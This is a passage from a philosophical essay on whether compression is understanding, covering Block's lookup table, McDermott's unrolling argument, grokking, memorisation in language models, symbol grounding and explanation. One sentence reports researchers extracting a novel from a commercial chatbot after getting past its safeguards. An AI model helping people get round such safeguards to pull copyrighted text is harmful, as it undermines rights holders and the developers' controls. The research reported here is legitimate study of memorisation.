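| The same density, but only as far as signals can travel during the test | 27 seconds |
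| A sphere the size of the Earth, same density | 25 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

A universe ten times as old would add about half a second to the first figure.

Shieber counts only as many conversations as the information content of English implies. The computer scientist Drew McDermott counted what a judge could actually type. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits each message to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 commonest words. That leaves about $10^{367}$ possible messages per turn, whereas the visible universe contains only about $10^{185}$ Planck volumes. For an hour of 50 exchanges he puts the table at about $10^{17,500}$ entries. (Multiplying his own figures gives nearer $10^{18,350}$, and Shieber's rate gives about $10^{18,000}$ conversations in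 an hour.)

### Block's answer

Block knew that his machine was too big to build, since he estimated that it would have to store $10^{1500}$ conversations. He replied that it only needs to be logically possible, because the thesis he was attacking is a claim about what intelligence is. Similarly, we wouldn't need a biology experiment to refute a definition of life that made paper clips alive. He also suggested that physics might allow infinitely divisible matter, in which case the tape could fit inside a head. Even if physics rules that out, he thought the limit would be a fact about storage and the speed of light rather than about minds.

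He also considered an amendment much like Dowe and Hájek's, which says that intelligence is sensible behaviour from a system that avoids an exponential explosion of search. He replied that anyone who accepts this concedes that intelligence depends on how a system works inside. He called the amendment ad hoc and saw a problem with either reading of "avoid". If it means never using a method that leads to such an explosion, human beings might fail the condition, since our own methods may only postpone it. If it means postponing the explosion long enough, some cut-down version of his machine might pass.

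Block is right that an imaginary case can refute a definition, and a behaviourist who adds a size limit to exclude his machine has changed the theory. Someone who holds that understanding is compression can add the limit without such a change, because their theory already takes into account the length of what a system stores. The limit is therefore not ad hoc for them, and Block's machine is not a counterexample to their view if they count the length of the model, $L(M)$.

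Shieber's calculation matters for the evidence claim, which concerns systems that people might meet. After an hour of sensible conversation with something, a judge can be certain it isn't a table of that kind. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, think Turing needed nothing more, because he never defined thinking and claimed only that a machine that does well in his test does in fact think.

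The reply from size rules out the lookup table but little else. Llama 2 takes up about $10^{11}$ bits, so it is shorter than a table for an hour-long conversation by a factor with about 18,000 digits. The same is true of every other program anyone has written, good or bad. A program could therefore be far smaller than the table and converse well while still understanding little.

Block's cut-down machine might fill that gap. He noted that real people get bored, ramble and misread questions, so a machine that only had to match them could combine a modest number of stored conversations with some tricks. McDermott has the better argument. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every possible name, while a program with a slot for the name needs only one set and has begun to keep track of who it is talking to. McDermott argues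 that nobody has shown how to shrink the table substantially without doing serious work on meaning and on what makes conversations coherent. He hasn't proved that it is impossible, but his example shows why shrinking a table tends to require finding structure in its contents.

### Short programs can be shallow

Even if a lookup table fails to understand because it is too long, being short isn't enough for understanding. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist, is short but doesn't understand. Block describes a version in 200 lines of BASIC. It ranks keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" brings up a stock reply about fathers, and if it finds no keyword it may fall back on something the user said earlier. It fooled people briefly. A defender of compression can easily dismiss ELIZA, because it would predict very badly what a person would say next,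 so $L(D \mid M)$ would be large.

Book B is harder to dismiss, because it is short and never wrong. Levesque concedes that someone who follows it may not realise they are adding, or even that the marks have anything to do with counting. He says they know *how* to add, but it would be odd to say they understand addition. They couldn't explain why one carries a digit, or use a sum to check whether there are enough chairs for the guests, even though few descriptions of the sums could be shorter than the book they are following.

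A defender can exclude this case by requiring more data. A description that covered counting, subtraction, measuring and word problems as well as sums would have to relate addition to the rest of arithmetic, which Book B couldn't handle. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the range of the data matter as much as the length of the description, and the theory doesn't specify what range is enough.

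Block also proposed a machine that computes the path of every particle in your body and so does whatever you would do. It would be vastly smaller than the table and could run for a decade as easily as for an hour. He thinks it wouldn't be intelligent, but he only sketches an argument, and the example is much weaker than the table. Each step of your thinking corresponds to some part of the calculation, so many people will conclude that the machine thinks.

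### A table with a short description

Book A, the standard example of something that compresses nothing, has a very short description. A program not much longer than Book B could print it by running through every list of twenty numbers, adding each list and writing down the result. Book A's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore tiny, even though the book wouldn't fit in the universe. To say that Book A compresses nothing, a defender must count the length of what the person in the room has stored, not of the shortest program that could produce it.

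McDermott uses a similar fact about conversation to argue that Block's machine might be intelligent after all. He starts by assuming that some ordinary program is an accurate model of Aunt Bertha's mind. It has a store of beliefs and a loop that reads a message, replies and updates the beliefs. Then he transforms it:

1. Replace the instruction "read a message and react to it" with a separate branch for each of the $10^{367}$ messages the judge could send.
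2. In each branch the message is now fixed, so work out the reply and the updated beliefs in advance and write them in.
3. Do the same for the second message within each branch, then the third, until the hour has run out in every branch.
4. Rearrange the branches into a single list of conditions of the form "if the judge has said this, then this, reply with that".

The list is Block's table. Each step requires no thought and leaves the program's replies unchanged. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the intelligent program stops being intelligent, and concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

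The argument removes one of Block's reasons for calling the machine stupid, since nobody had to write Aunt Bertha's replies. But it doesn't follow that nothing is lost as the program is unrolled. A man who loses one hair at a time goes bald, although no single hair makes the difference. The change here is also easy to measure, because each round of unrolling makes the program about $10^{367}$ times longer.

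McDermott describes the extra length as repetition of facts. The original program stores the name of Aunt Bertha's husband, Herb, once and consults it whenever the subject comes up. Unrolling the program writes "Herb" into an immense number of branches, and the program finally discards the stored belief because it is no longer used. Changing the original record to "Frank" would change every later answer about her husband, but changing one entry in the table would change only that answer, and the others would contradict it.

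This suggests that length is only a rough guide to what matters. Compilers, the programs that translate software into machine instructions, often unroll a loop a little, writing a step out three times instead of looping three times, because the result runs faster. We wouldn't say that a chess program understands chess less well after that. The unrolled program is longer but still uses the same stored facts for many purposes. The full table doesn't reuse facts at all. It also has no entries for anything after the hour is up, whereas the original program could continue into a second hour if someone removed the timer.

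People who share McDermott's intuition that the full table still understands should reject the necessity claim, because on their view the table understands without holding any short description. People who share Block's intuition can keep the necessity claim, but must accept that two systems can give identical replies for an hour and still differ in understanding. The second position seems better, because the unrolling used the original program's knowledge to work out every reply in advance. The table's replies are therefore evidence that something understood, but not that the table does.

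### From memorising to a rule

Real neural networks can start as something like a table and turn into something like Book B. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in *Grokking*. They trained small Transformers on arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, and kept some of the sums back as a test. One network got nearly all its training sums right within 1,000 steps of training, but it did hardly better than chance on the test sums until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right.

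In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. Their network added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Someone who had only memorised those answers would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer to any other pair. The trained network instead represented each number as an angle on a circle, at several speeds of rotation, combined the angles using trigonometric identities, and chose the answer that fitted best. The researchers found that this mechanism formed gradually while test accuracy stayed low, and that accuracy jumped only when training removed the memorised answers.

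Their training included weight decay, a penalty that pulls every parameter towards zero. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued that the network comes to use the rule instead of memorising because the rule incurs a smaller penalty. The penalty for memorising grows with every extra example, while the penalty for the rule stays the same, so there should be a critical amount of data above which the rule's penalty is smaller. They confirmed a surprising consequence, that a network which has learned the rule goes back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. The 50-bit weather rule had a similar threshold, at 95 days.

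The network has the same number of parameters throughout, and far more than the table has entries, so by a simple count of storage the rule is no shorter than the table. Its parameters are smaller in total once it learns the rule, but that shortens the description only in a code that expects parameters near zero. Even so, these studies are the clearest evidence that a preference for small parameters can push a network from stored answers to a general method. Much like the person with Book B, the resulting network can add any pair correctly without understanding what numbers are for.

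### How much language models memorise

Language models are far too small to store all their training text, as the Llama 2 comparison showed. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured how much the models can store. They trained models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns, so a model could do well only by memorising them. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised until they reached this capacity, then memorised less about each example as they began to generalise.

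At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could store about 25 billion bits, or roughly 3 gigabytes, which is about 0.013 bits for each of its 2 trillion training tokens. This estimate extrapolates beyond the models the researchers trained, the largest of which had about 1.5 billion parameters.

Books and models vary widely around this average, however. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave open models 50 tokens from a book and checked whether they continued with exactly the next 50. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did so more than half the time. Most of the other books were much harder to extract. In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported similar tests on commercial chatbots. They recovered about 96% of the same novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after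 getting past its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

A good compressor should memorise a famous book. If the training text contains 100 copies of a novel as long as the earlier detective story, storing it once saves nearly 26 million bits. Compression therefore pushes a model to learn general rules when it sees many different sums, and to memorise a text that it sees repeatedly. A model that can recite the novel has compressed its training text well, but it could do that without following the story.

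## The objection that symbols need grounding

Someone following Levesque's pamphlet can add any list of numbers without knowing that the marks have anything to do with counting. According to the grounding objection, a language model uses every word this way, because nothing connects its words to what they stand for. The size limit that excluded Block's table doesn't answer this objection, because a short program can lack grounding too.

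### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In the Chinese Room thought experiment, published in 1980, Searle imagines himself answering Chinese questions by following a rule book. The rules are in English and mention only the shapes of the symbols. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never sufficient by itself for understanding. He still believed that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines.

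The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and would still understand nothing. This doesn't settle much, since anyone who believed that the room understood Chinese can say that the program in his head does too. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also point out that Searle never explains what he means by understanding.

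In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could mean something to the machine, and not just to the people who read them. If you knew no language and had only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, looking up one string of shapes would lead you to more shapes. Harnad concluded that a system's symbols can't all get their meanings from other symbols. Some must get them from the world, as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains, or the symbols' meanings will be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

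Harnad thought that machines could solve this problem. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he wanted to tie a basic set of symbols to sensory input, first through copies of sensory patterns and then through the features that distinguish one category from another. The machine could form other symbols by combining these. If it has grounded "horse" and "stripes", it can learn "zebra" from a description. His conclusion therefore excludes purely symbolic systems but not hybrids.

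The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They call the observable side of language (marks, sounds and bytes) "form", and they define meaning as the relation between a form and the speaker's communicative intent. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning.

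Bender and Koller illustrate the objection with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies very well. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only send a vague, friendly reply because it has never seen a coconut or a rope. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only sticks, it can't offer any useful advice.

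Bender and Koller make a claim about principle and a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has held up poorly. They gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that models often gave plausible answers to such questions. Bender and Koller had argued that an octopus without meaning would need to memorise infinitely many message-reply pairs, rather like Block's machine. But a system that finds general rules in text doesn't need to store every reply, so it can handle new messages whether or not it has learned meaning in their sense.

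The claim about principle doesn't depend on how the octopus behaves, but it does depend on defining meaning by communicative intent. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that critics of this kind judge models by contestable theories of language. That is a fair criticism of this definition, but one form of the grounding objection needs no theory of meaning.

### Renaming every symbol

Take a long text $x$ and swap two words throughout, so that every "elm" becomes "beech" and every "beech" becomes "elm". Or go further and shuffle the whole vocabulary by some one-to-one renaming $r$. A program can print the renamed text by printing the original and applying $r$, and it can recover the original by undoing $r$. The shortest descriptions therefore differ very little:

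$$|K(r(x)) - K(x)| \le K(r) + \text{a constant}$$

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Specifying a random shuffle of all of them takes about 433,000 bits, or 54 kilobytes, which is negligible compared with its training text. Specifying a swap of just two words takes a few dozen bits. A network trained on the shuffled text doesn't need even this small amount of extra information. It receives each token as an arbitrary number and starts from random parameters, so on average it would compress the shuffled text exactly as well as the original.

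If someone swaps the 1s and 0s in the weather record, so that 1 now means dry, the rule "same as yesterday" doesn't change. The same rule and 519 bits could also describe whether a shop was open, so the length of the description doesn't determine whether it is about rain.

Text still contains clues to what its words refer to. A reader who already knows the words "bark" and "disease" can learn from books that beeches have smooth bark and that a disease killed most of the elms, and so work out which tree is which. But the renaming can shuffle every word at once, which leaves the reader with no known words to work from.

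In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made a closely related objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided that there are enough of them. For example, a spoon, Napoleon and the number 7 stand in the same kind of order as three stations along a railway line, if we may choose any ordering relation we want. So saying that *some* relation among things in the world has a certain structure tells us almost nothing except how many things there are. Like the argument from renaming symbols, this shows that a pattern of relations fits many different subjects equally well, though Newman changes the things described instead of the symbols.

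*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) points out that Newman's objection applies only if any relation will do. If we specify the relation in advance, such as similarity in colour, then finding that a model arranges colour words in a matching pattern is a real discovery. Newman himself proposed this remedy. But the researchers who find such a match specify the relation themselves. To say that the model's pattern is *about* colour, a defender needs some further fact linking the pattern to colours, and code length isn't such a fact.

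### Two theorems about learning from text

Two formal results with the same lead author seem to support opposite conclusions. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from Bender and Koller's concession that a learner gets some information about what code does if it can recognise assertions, the tests in which programmers state that one expression should equal another. The paper idealises this by letting the learner ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always get a true answer. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many questions about each expression, it has a representation that can be used to tell whether two expressions are equal in any context where both make sense.

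This is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 6" does in ordinary arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals the expression, and stores the position of the first that does, so expressions with equal values get the same position.

Learning meaning without grounding can become impossible when the value of an expression depends on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages, each with a secret number $M$ that may be infinite. Programs in each language can test whether a given $n$ is less than $M$. Suppose the learner tries various values of $n$ up to 1,000 and the test always comes out true. $M$ could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The learner will store the same representation in both cases, so in one of them it will be wrong about $n = 1{,}001$. However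 many values it tests, the same problem arises at some larger number.

The theorem is correct, but it seems less relevant to grounding than the paper's title suggests. Someone who could run the programs but not look up $M$ would get the same answers and be just as stuck. The difficulty comes from having finite evidence about infinitely many cases. The researchers also allow no errors, and they note that a small number of questions is enough if $n$ has an upper limit. They make no strong claim about natural languages, although they expect them to be harder.

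Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove something more encouraging. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. They show that a model with perfect probabilities contains this information, on certain assumptions about speakers. In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe, and $x$ entails $y$ exactly when a speaker who has said $x$ is as likely to say $y$ next as to repeat $x$:

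$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two cats, with equal probability, and the language has only three sentences: "John has at least one cat", "John has at least two cats" and "John is John". If he has two cats, all three are true and a speaker says each with probability 1/3. The probability of hearing "at least two" and then "at least one" is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. The probability of hearing "at least two" twice is the same, so "at least two" entails "at least one". The probability of hearing "at least one" and then "at least two" is also 1/27, but the probability of hearing "at least one" twice is 13/108, more than three times as high, because a speaker can also say it twice when John has one cat. "At least one" therefore doesn't entail "at least two".

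Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes speakers who balance how much they tell the listener against the effort of saying it, an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. If $\$$ marks the end of a text, $x$ now entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

Merrill and colleagues calculate that estimating these probabilities by counting would take about $10^{10}$ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. A trained model could do better than counting, but the test depends on $p(yy)$, the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. People rarely write like that, so getting this probability wrong barely affects a model's average code length. In a toy language with seven utterances and three possible worlds, a simple model separated entailed pairs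 from others better than chance, but the researchers doubted that the large models of the time could do so for English.

The theorems don't conflict, because they make different assumptions about the learner. In the 2021 theorem, the learner gets finitely many answers and must handle every language in an infinite family exactly. In the 2022 theorem, the learner already has the exact probability of every text, which no finite sample provides, and its user knows how speakers decide what to say. A perfect distribution over texts that included tests for every $n$ would also reveal the secret $M$.

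Neither theorem establishes what any word refers to. If we replace "cat" with "dog" throughout the example, the probabilities and the entailments stay the same. Accordingly, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen say that ideal models encode meaning in an "inferentialist sense".

### Meaning as a role in inference

Some philosophers think the important sense of meaning is a word's role in inference. To grasp "and", for example, is to know that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and that each of them follows from "A and B". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied a similar view to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that a word's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, and that many meaningful words refer to nothing. People understand "unicorn", for instance, even though unicorns don't exist. If this view is right, a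 system that learns the relations among words by predicting text has learned much of what those words mean.

This reply works very well for some words. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations fully determine the meaning of logical connectives, and perhaps of words like "but" and "therefore". Much of mathematics and law seems similar, since what matters about a prime number or a mortgage is mostly what follows from something being one. But the reply faces the renaming problem again with words like "elm" and "beech". Many networks of relations are equally coherent, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think something outside the network has to pick out the one that fits our world.

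### Reference from the speech community

People's words seem to get that outside connection from other people. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence falsely credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" refers to Peano even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone.

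Luke's word refers because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Philosophers call this view externalism. Its best-known illustration is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew any chemistry, speakers on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water", yet their words referred to different liquids. Putnam also noted that he could talk about elms without being able to tell them from beeches, because he relied on people who could.

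Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a language model trained only on text could still use words to refer to things. The words in its training data have histories that connect them to things, and a speaker can refer to something with a word without having access to that word's history. Whether a model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do belong, since membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, but they warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learned to hold conversations on it, most people would presumably say that his words referred to things outside the chamber.

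Externalism answers the renaming argument because the history of words can fix what they refer to, even though code length can't. A community that used "elm" for beeches would produce different texts with a different history, and "elm" in a model trained on them would refer to beeches. But this answer is a problem for anyone who thinks that compression is what matters. If the ants had accidentally traced an entire library, a model trained on it would have exactly the same code length as one trained on the human version, but its words would refer to nothing.

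Inherited reference also isn't enough for understanding. Luke refers to Peano but understands almost nothing about him. The words in a file restored by gzip refer too, but nobody would say gzip knows what they mean. The best version of the reply therefore combines inheritance with inference. The community connects the words to things, and the model uses the words competently because it grasps how they relate to one another.

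Some of the words that language models use are hard to explain as inheriting their meaning from human texts. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that a model's words have meaning only in the way that words in a library's books do. Suppose a model coins "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre. If nobody has called him that before, the name's reference can't come from earlier uses. Names for something in a picture the model has just drawn are even harder to explain, because the thing didn't exist when people wrote the training text. So either these names get their reference from human texts less directly than by copying, or the models help determine what the names refer to.

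### Feedback, images and actions

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show what that contribution might be. They separate five things that researchers call grounding, including links from words to sensory images, to other words and to entries in a database. These links connect one representation to another but don't explain how any of them connects to the world. Only referential grounding, which ties a representation to the thing it is about, answers Harnad. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

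Their proposal has two conditions. The model's internal states must carry information about things in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. The connection can be indirect, just as most people can think about enriched uranium without having been near any. The states must also have acquired, through learning or selection, the function of representing the world accurately, because a representation must be capable of being wrong.

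Text prediction has trouble with the second condition. If a model predicts "Gödel" where the text has "Peano", its prediction is wrong even though Gödel is the right answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a better standard in training with human feedback, where people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, and the model is trained further to give the kinds of answers they preferred. They are more tentative about prediction alone, but suggest that in a domain like a board game, learning the rules may be the most efficient way to predict the next move, which would give the model the function of tracking the game. This is close to Sutskever's argument that text is a projection of the world.

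A rater who believes a falsehood will reward it, so one could argue that feedback only teaches a model to please raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer part of this objection by noting that a representation can have the function of being accurate and still often be inaccurate. It is debatable whether training on feedback gives models the function of being accurate or of winning approval. The standard is much clearer when developers reward a model for writing programs that run correctly. A model that runs its own code also sees the output, which Bender and Koller's imagined learner of Java never did.

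In 1980 Searle rejected a version of what seems a more obvious answer, adding pictures. If someone connects a camera to the Chinese room, he argued, the man inside just receives more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point with a hypothetical implant that records everything people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict these recordings would have a rich link between "coconut" and the look of a coconut, but it would still only be predicting recordings. The renaming argument also applies to images, since exchanging light and dark in every image takes only a few bits to describe.

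Taken this far, though, the objection would also rule out human understanding. A brain, too, receives only signals, and nobody concludes that we can't understand "coconut". Presumably we can because coconuts cause some of those signals and we can be wrong about coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with captions, is grounded, because they think its training sets no standard for being right or wrong about the world. That seems too strict. If CLIP matches "elm" to a photograph of a beech, it has made a mistake about a tree, and training penalises that kind of mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't doubt the grounding of an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. It looked at an unfamiliar object, received the sentence "This is a dax", and earned a reward for picking up the dax when told to.

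In the final version of their paper, published in a journal in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière still hold that models can meet both conditions without images or a body. In a blog post about the paper, they say that since 2023 models have become more multimodal and more often have tools to use. Bender and Koller said that their argument didn't apply to systems whose data go beyond form, so it largely doesn't apply to these models. But this doesn't show that compressing text is enough to understand a language, because any understanding these models have comes partly from the added data and feedback.

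### Languages and subject matters

If we claim that compressing data about the planets amounts to understanding them, we can assume the data are about planets, because astronomers made the observations. We can't make a similar assumption when the claim is about a language, because understanding a language includes knowing what its words are about.

If a system compresses only text, the grounding objection defeats the claim that compression is sufficient for understanding a language, and therefore also the claim that compression and understanding are identical. Two models could compress their texts equally well even if only one model's words referred to things. A defender could reasonably require the text to have the right history, but then compression alone isn't sufficient. Even with that history, a system that can't recognise anything red arguably has an incomplete understanding of "red".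 The objection doesn't refute the claim that compression is necessary for understanding, because none of these cases involves understanding without compression. Compression can also still be evidence of understanding. Code length doesn't show whether words are grounded, but for models trained on what people wrote, it can be a good sign of how well they have learned the relations among words.

The objection defeats none of the four claims when they concern understanding a subject matter. It adds the condition that something must connect the description to the subject, but that connection can be inherited. Historians understand Rome through texts and remains, and a physicist who has been blind from birth can understand optics. The condition has little force in pure mathematics, because the structure is the subject. The exceptions are subjects like birdwatching or wine tasting, where part of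 understanding is recognising the thing in front of you. A model that had compressed every field guide but couldn't pick out a wren would understand rather little about birdwatching, though it would understand a good deal about birds.

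## The objection that understanding requires explanation

A description can predict the planets' positions perfectly without explaining why they move as they do. In the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch (1996) argues that such a description alone doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the planets. He imagines memorising a formula that gives every planetary position in the astronomical archives. The formula is easier to remember than the archives and works for dates they don't cover. It may also be more accurate, because the archives contain errors of observation. Yet Deutsch thinks it "expresses no more understanding" than they do. He holds that we understand facts only when we can explain them, and that a summary doesn't explain anything.

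Chaitin would count the formula as a theory that explains the archives, because it is so much shorter than they are. If Deutsch is right, a description can be short, be about the right subject and predict well without explaining anything.

### An oracle that predicts everything

Deutsch's main argument is a thought experiment in which an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an "oracle" that predicts the result of any experiment we describe but never explains anything. If theories are only tools for making predictions, as instrumentalists think, then once we had the oracle we would need theories only for entertainment.

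Deutsch asks how the oracle would help us build a spaceship. It could predict how a particular design would fly, but someone would have to produce the design. If it predicted that the ship would explode on take-off, the engineers would still have to work out how to prevent that, and they couldn't begin without understanding how the ship was supposed to work. Similarly, scientists could ask what a test of a theory would show, but only once they had the theory. The oracle would therefore remove the need for laboratories but not for theories. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already an oracle of this kind, since it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out.

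He slightly understates what the engineers could do. If they suspected 50 parts of causing the explosion, they could ask about 50 designs, each with one part replaced, and might find the faulty part in an afternoon. But they could do this only because they already had some idea of which parts mattered and what could replace them. Without that, a design with 300 yes-or-no choices would leave them about $10^{90}$ versions to ask about.

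Deutsch allows a partial exception for weather forecasts, since a complete and perfect forecast might satisfy us almost as well as an explanation. Real forecasts are incomplete, so the reasons behind them matter. For example, he would take more precautions if forecasters expected wind from a distant hurricane than if they expected it from a nearby area of high pressure.

The story shows that someone can have access to good predictions without understanding, and a defender of compression can accept this. Even if the oracle has a short description of the world, the engineers don't. On Wilkenfeld's account, they are like someone who only knows which button starts a program. The person who memorised the planetary formula is a harder case, because they do have a short description.

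### What an explanation adds

Philosophers who think understanding depends on explanation disagree about what a person has to grasp. Stephen Grimm thinks a person has to see how a change in one thing would change another. Michael Strevens thinks a good explanation gives the causes of an event and leaves out whatever made no difference to it. Rasputin's killers poisoned him, but he survived the poison and drowned after they threw him into a river, so the poison doesn't belong in an explanation of his death.

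Leaving out irrelevant causes sounds much like compression. Wilkenfeld points out that mentioning the poison would lengthen the description without generating any more useful information about the death. But Strevens also requires what remains to be causal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts deducing an event from other facts as an explanation only if the deduction represents a causal process. Deducing a storm from a falling barometer doesn't qualify.

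Kareem Khalifa sets a lower bar for having some understanding. On his account, as Hubert and Malfatti (2023) summarise it in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, a person minimally understands why something happened if they believe that a certain fact explains it and this belief is approximately true. Other things being equal, they understand it better if they grasp more of the relevant explanations and the connections between them, or if their grasp is closer to scientific knowledge.

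Khalifa's notion of minimal understanding gives some reason to doubt that understanding requires compression. Wilkenfeld's daughter correctly believes that he was late because a meeting ran long, and that explanation is hardly shorter than the fact it explains. So she seems to understand something without compressing anything. A defender can reply that she must also know, at least roughly, that people can't come home while they are in meetings, and that this knowledge covers many other evenings. Wilkenfeld says that causal claims always have some generality. The reply seems right, although it means she compresses very little.

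Khalifa does not use description length to compare better and worse understanding. Hubert and Malfatti give the example of a falling cannonball, which physicists can explain either by Newton's law of gravitation or by the conservation of energy. They agree with Khalifa that a person who knows more explanations of something understands it better. But physicists can derive the energy explanation from Newton's law, so the shortest description would leave it out. Wilkenfeld could say that anyone who can derive the energy explanation already has it, just as anyone who knows the rule for the Fibonacci numbers already has the fiftieth one.

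Other accounts put more weight on what people can do. Alison Hills requires abilities such as following, constructing and modifying an explanation. Henk de Regt requires an intelligible theory, meaning one that a scientist can easily use. In physics, that often means anticipating a result without calculating it in detail. Wilkenfeld replies that people use these abilities when they unpack a compressed representation. That is true if the representation contains an explanation, but someone can unpack the planetary formula perfectly without being able to construct any explanation. Hubert and Malfatti think that even de Regt asks for too little. In their view, a scientist who applies a theory successfully and guesses its results correctly still has something to understand if they lack a clear picture of what the theory implies the world is made of.

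The philosopher John Greco separates what we understand from the "vehicle" by which we understand it. When a driver reads a fuel gauge, the gauge is the vehicle, but the belief she forms is about the fuel. A short description is also a vehicle, and its length doesn't determine what someone understands by using it. Someone may use it only to infer one fact from another, without knowing which depends on which. For example, a driver could infer the fuel level from the gauge reading, or the reading from the fuel level, without knowing that moving the needle wouldn't add fuel.

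### Two lamps that agree

Suppose a locked machine has two lamps on the front. Every minute, someone writes down which lamps are on. The left lamp, $X$, is on half the time, with no pattern. The right lamp, $Y$, matches it 90% of the time, and the exceptions have no pattern either. So both lamps are on in 45% of the entries, both are off in 45%, only the left is on in 5%, and only the right is on in 5%.

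Perhaps the left lamp comes on at random and switches the right one, with a faulty connection that fails a tenth of the time. Perhaps it is the other way round. The two explanations give exactly the same probabilities, because

$$P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

and each side is 1/2 × 9/10 when the lamps match and 1/2 × 1/10 when they don't. The average code length is therefore the same too:

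$$0.9 \times 1.152 + 0.1 \times 4.322 \approx 1.469 \text{ bits per entry}$$

A third possibility is that a hidden switch inside the machine goes on and off at random, and each lamp independently follows it about 94.7% of the time. The lamps then match 90% of the time, and the code length is again 1.469 bits.

The three explanations differ only in what would happen if someone opened the machine and took control of a lamp.

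| | Left lamp drives right | Right lamp drives left | Hidden switch drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per entry in the log | 1.469 | 1.469 | 1.469 |
| Chance the left lamp is on after someone turns the right one on | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Chance the right lamp is on after someone turns the left one on | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A person could compress this log as far as anyone can and still not know what would happen if they turned on the right lamp. Defenders of the sufficiency claim can't reply that this person didn't compress the log well enough, because no better compression is possible and a longer log would leave the same three explanations tied.

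### When someone touches the lamps

An obvious reply is to include interventions in the data. Suppose the left lamp drives the right one, and an engineer connects the right lamp to her own battery and switches it on and off. Someone who believed that the right lamp drives the left would expect the two to match 90% of the time. They would match only half the time, so this person would need about 1.74 bits to encode each state of the left lamp, when 1 bit would do. Over 14 trials, the excess would total about 10 bits on average, or odds of roughly 1,000 to 1 against that theory. The engineer would still have to take control of the left lamp to rule out the hidden switch.

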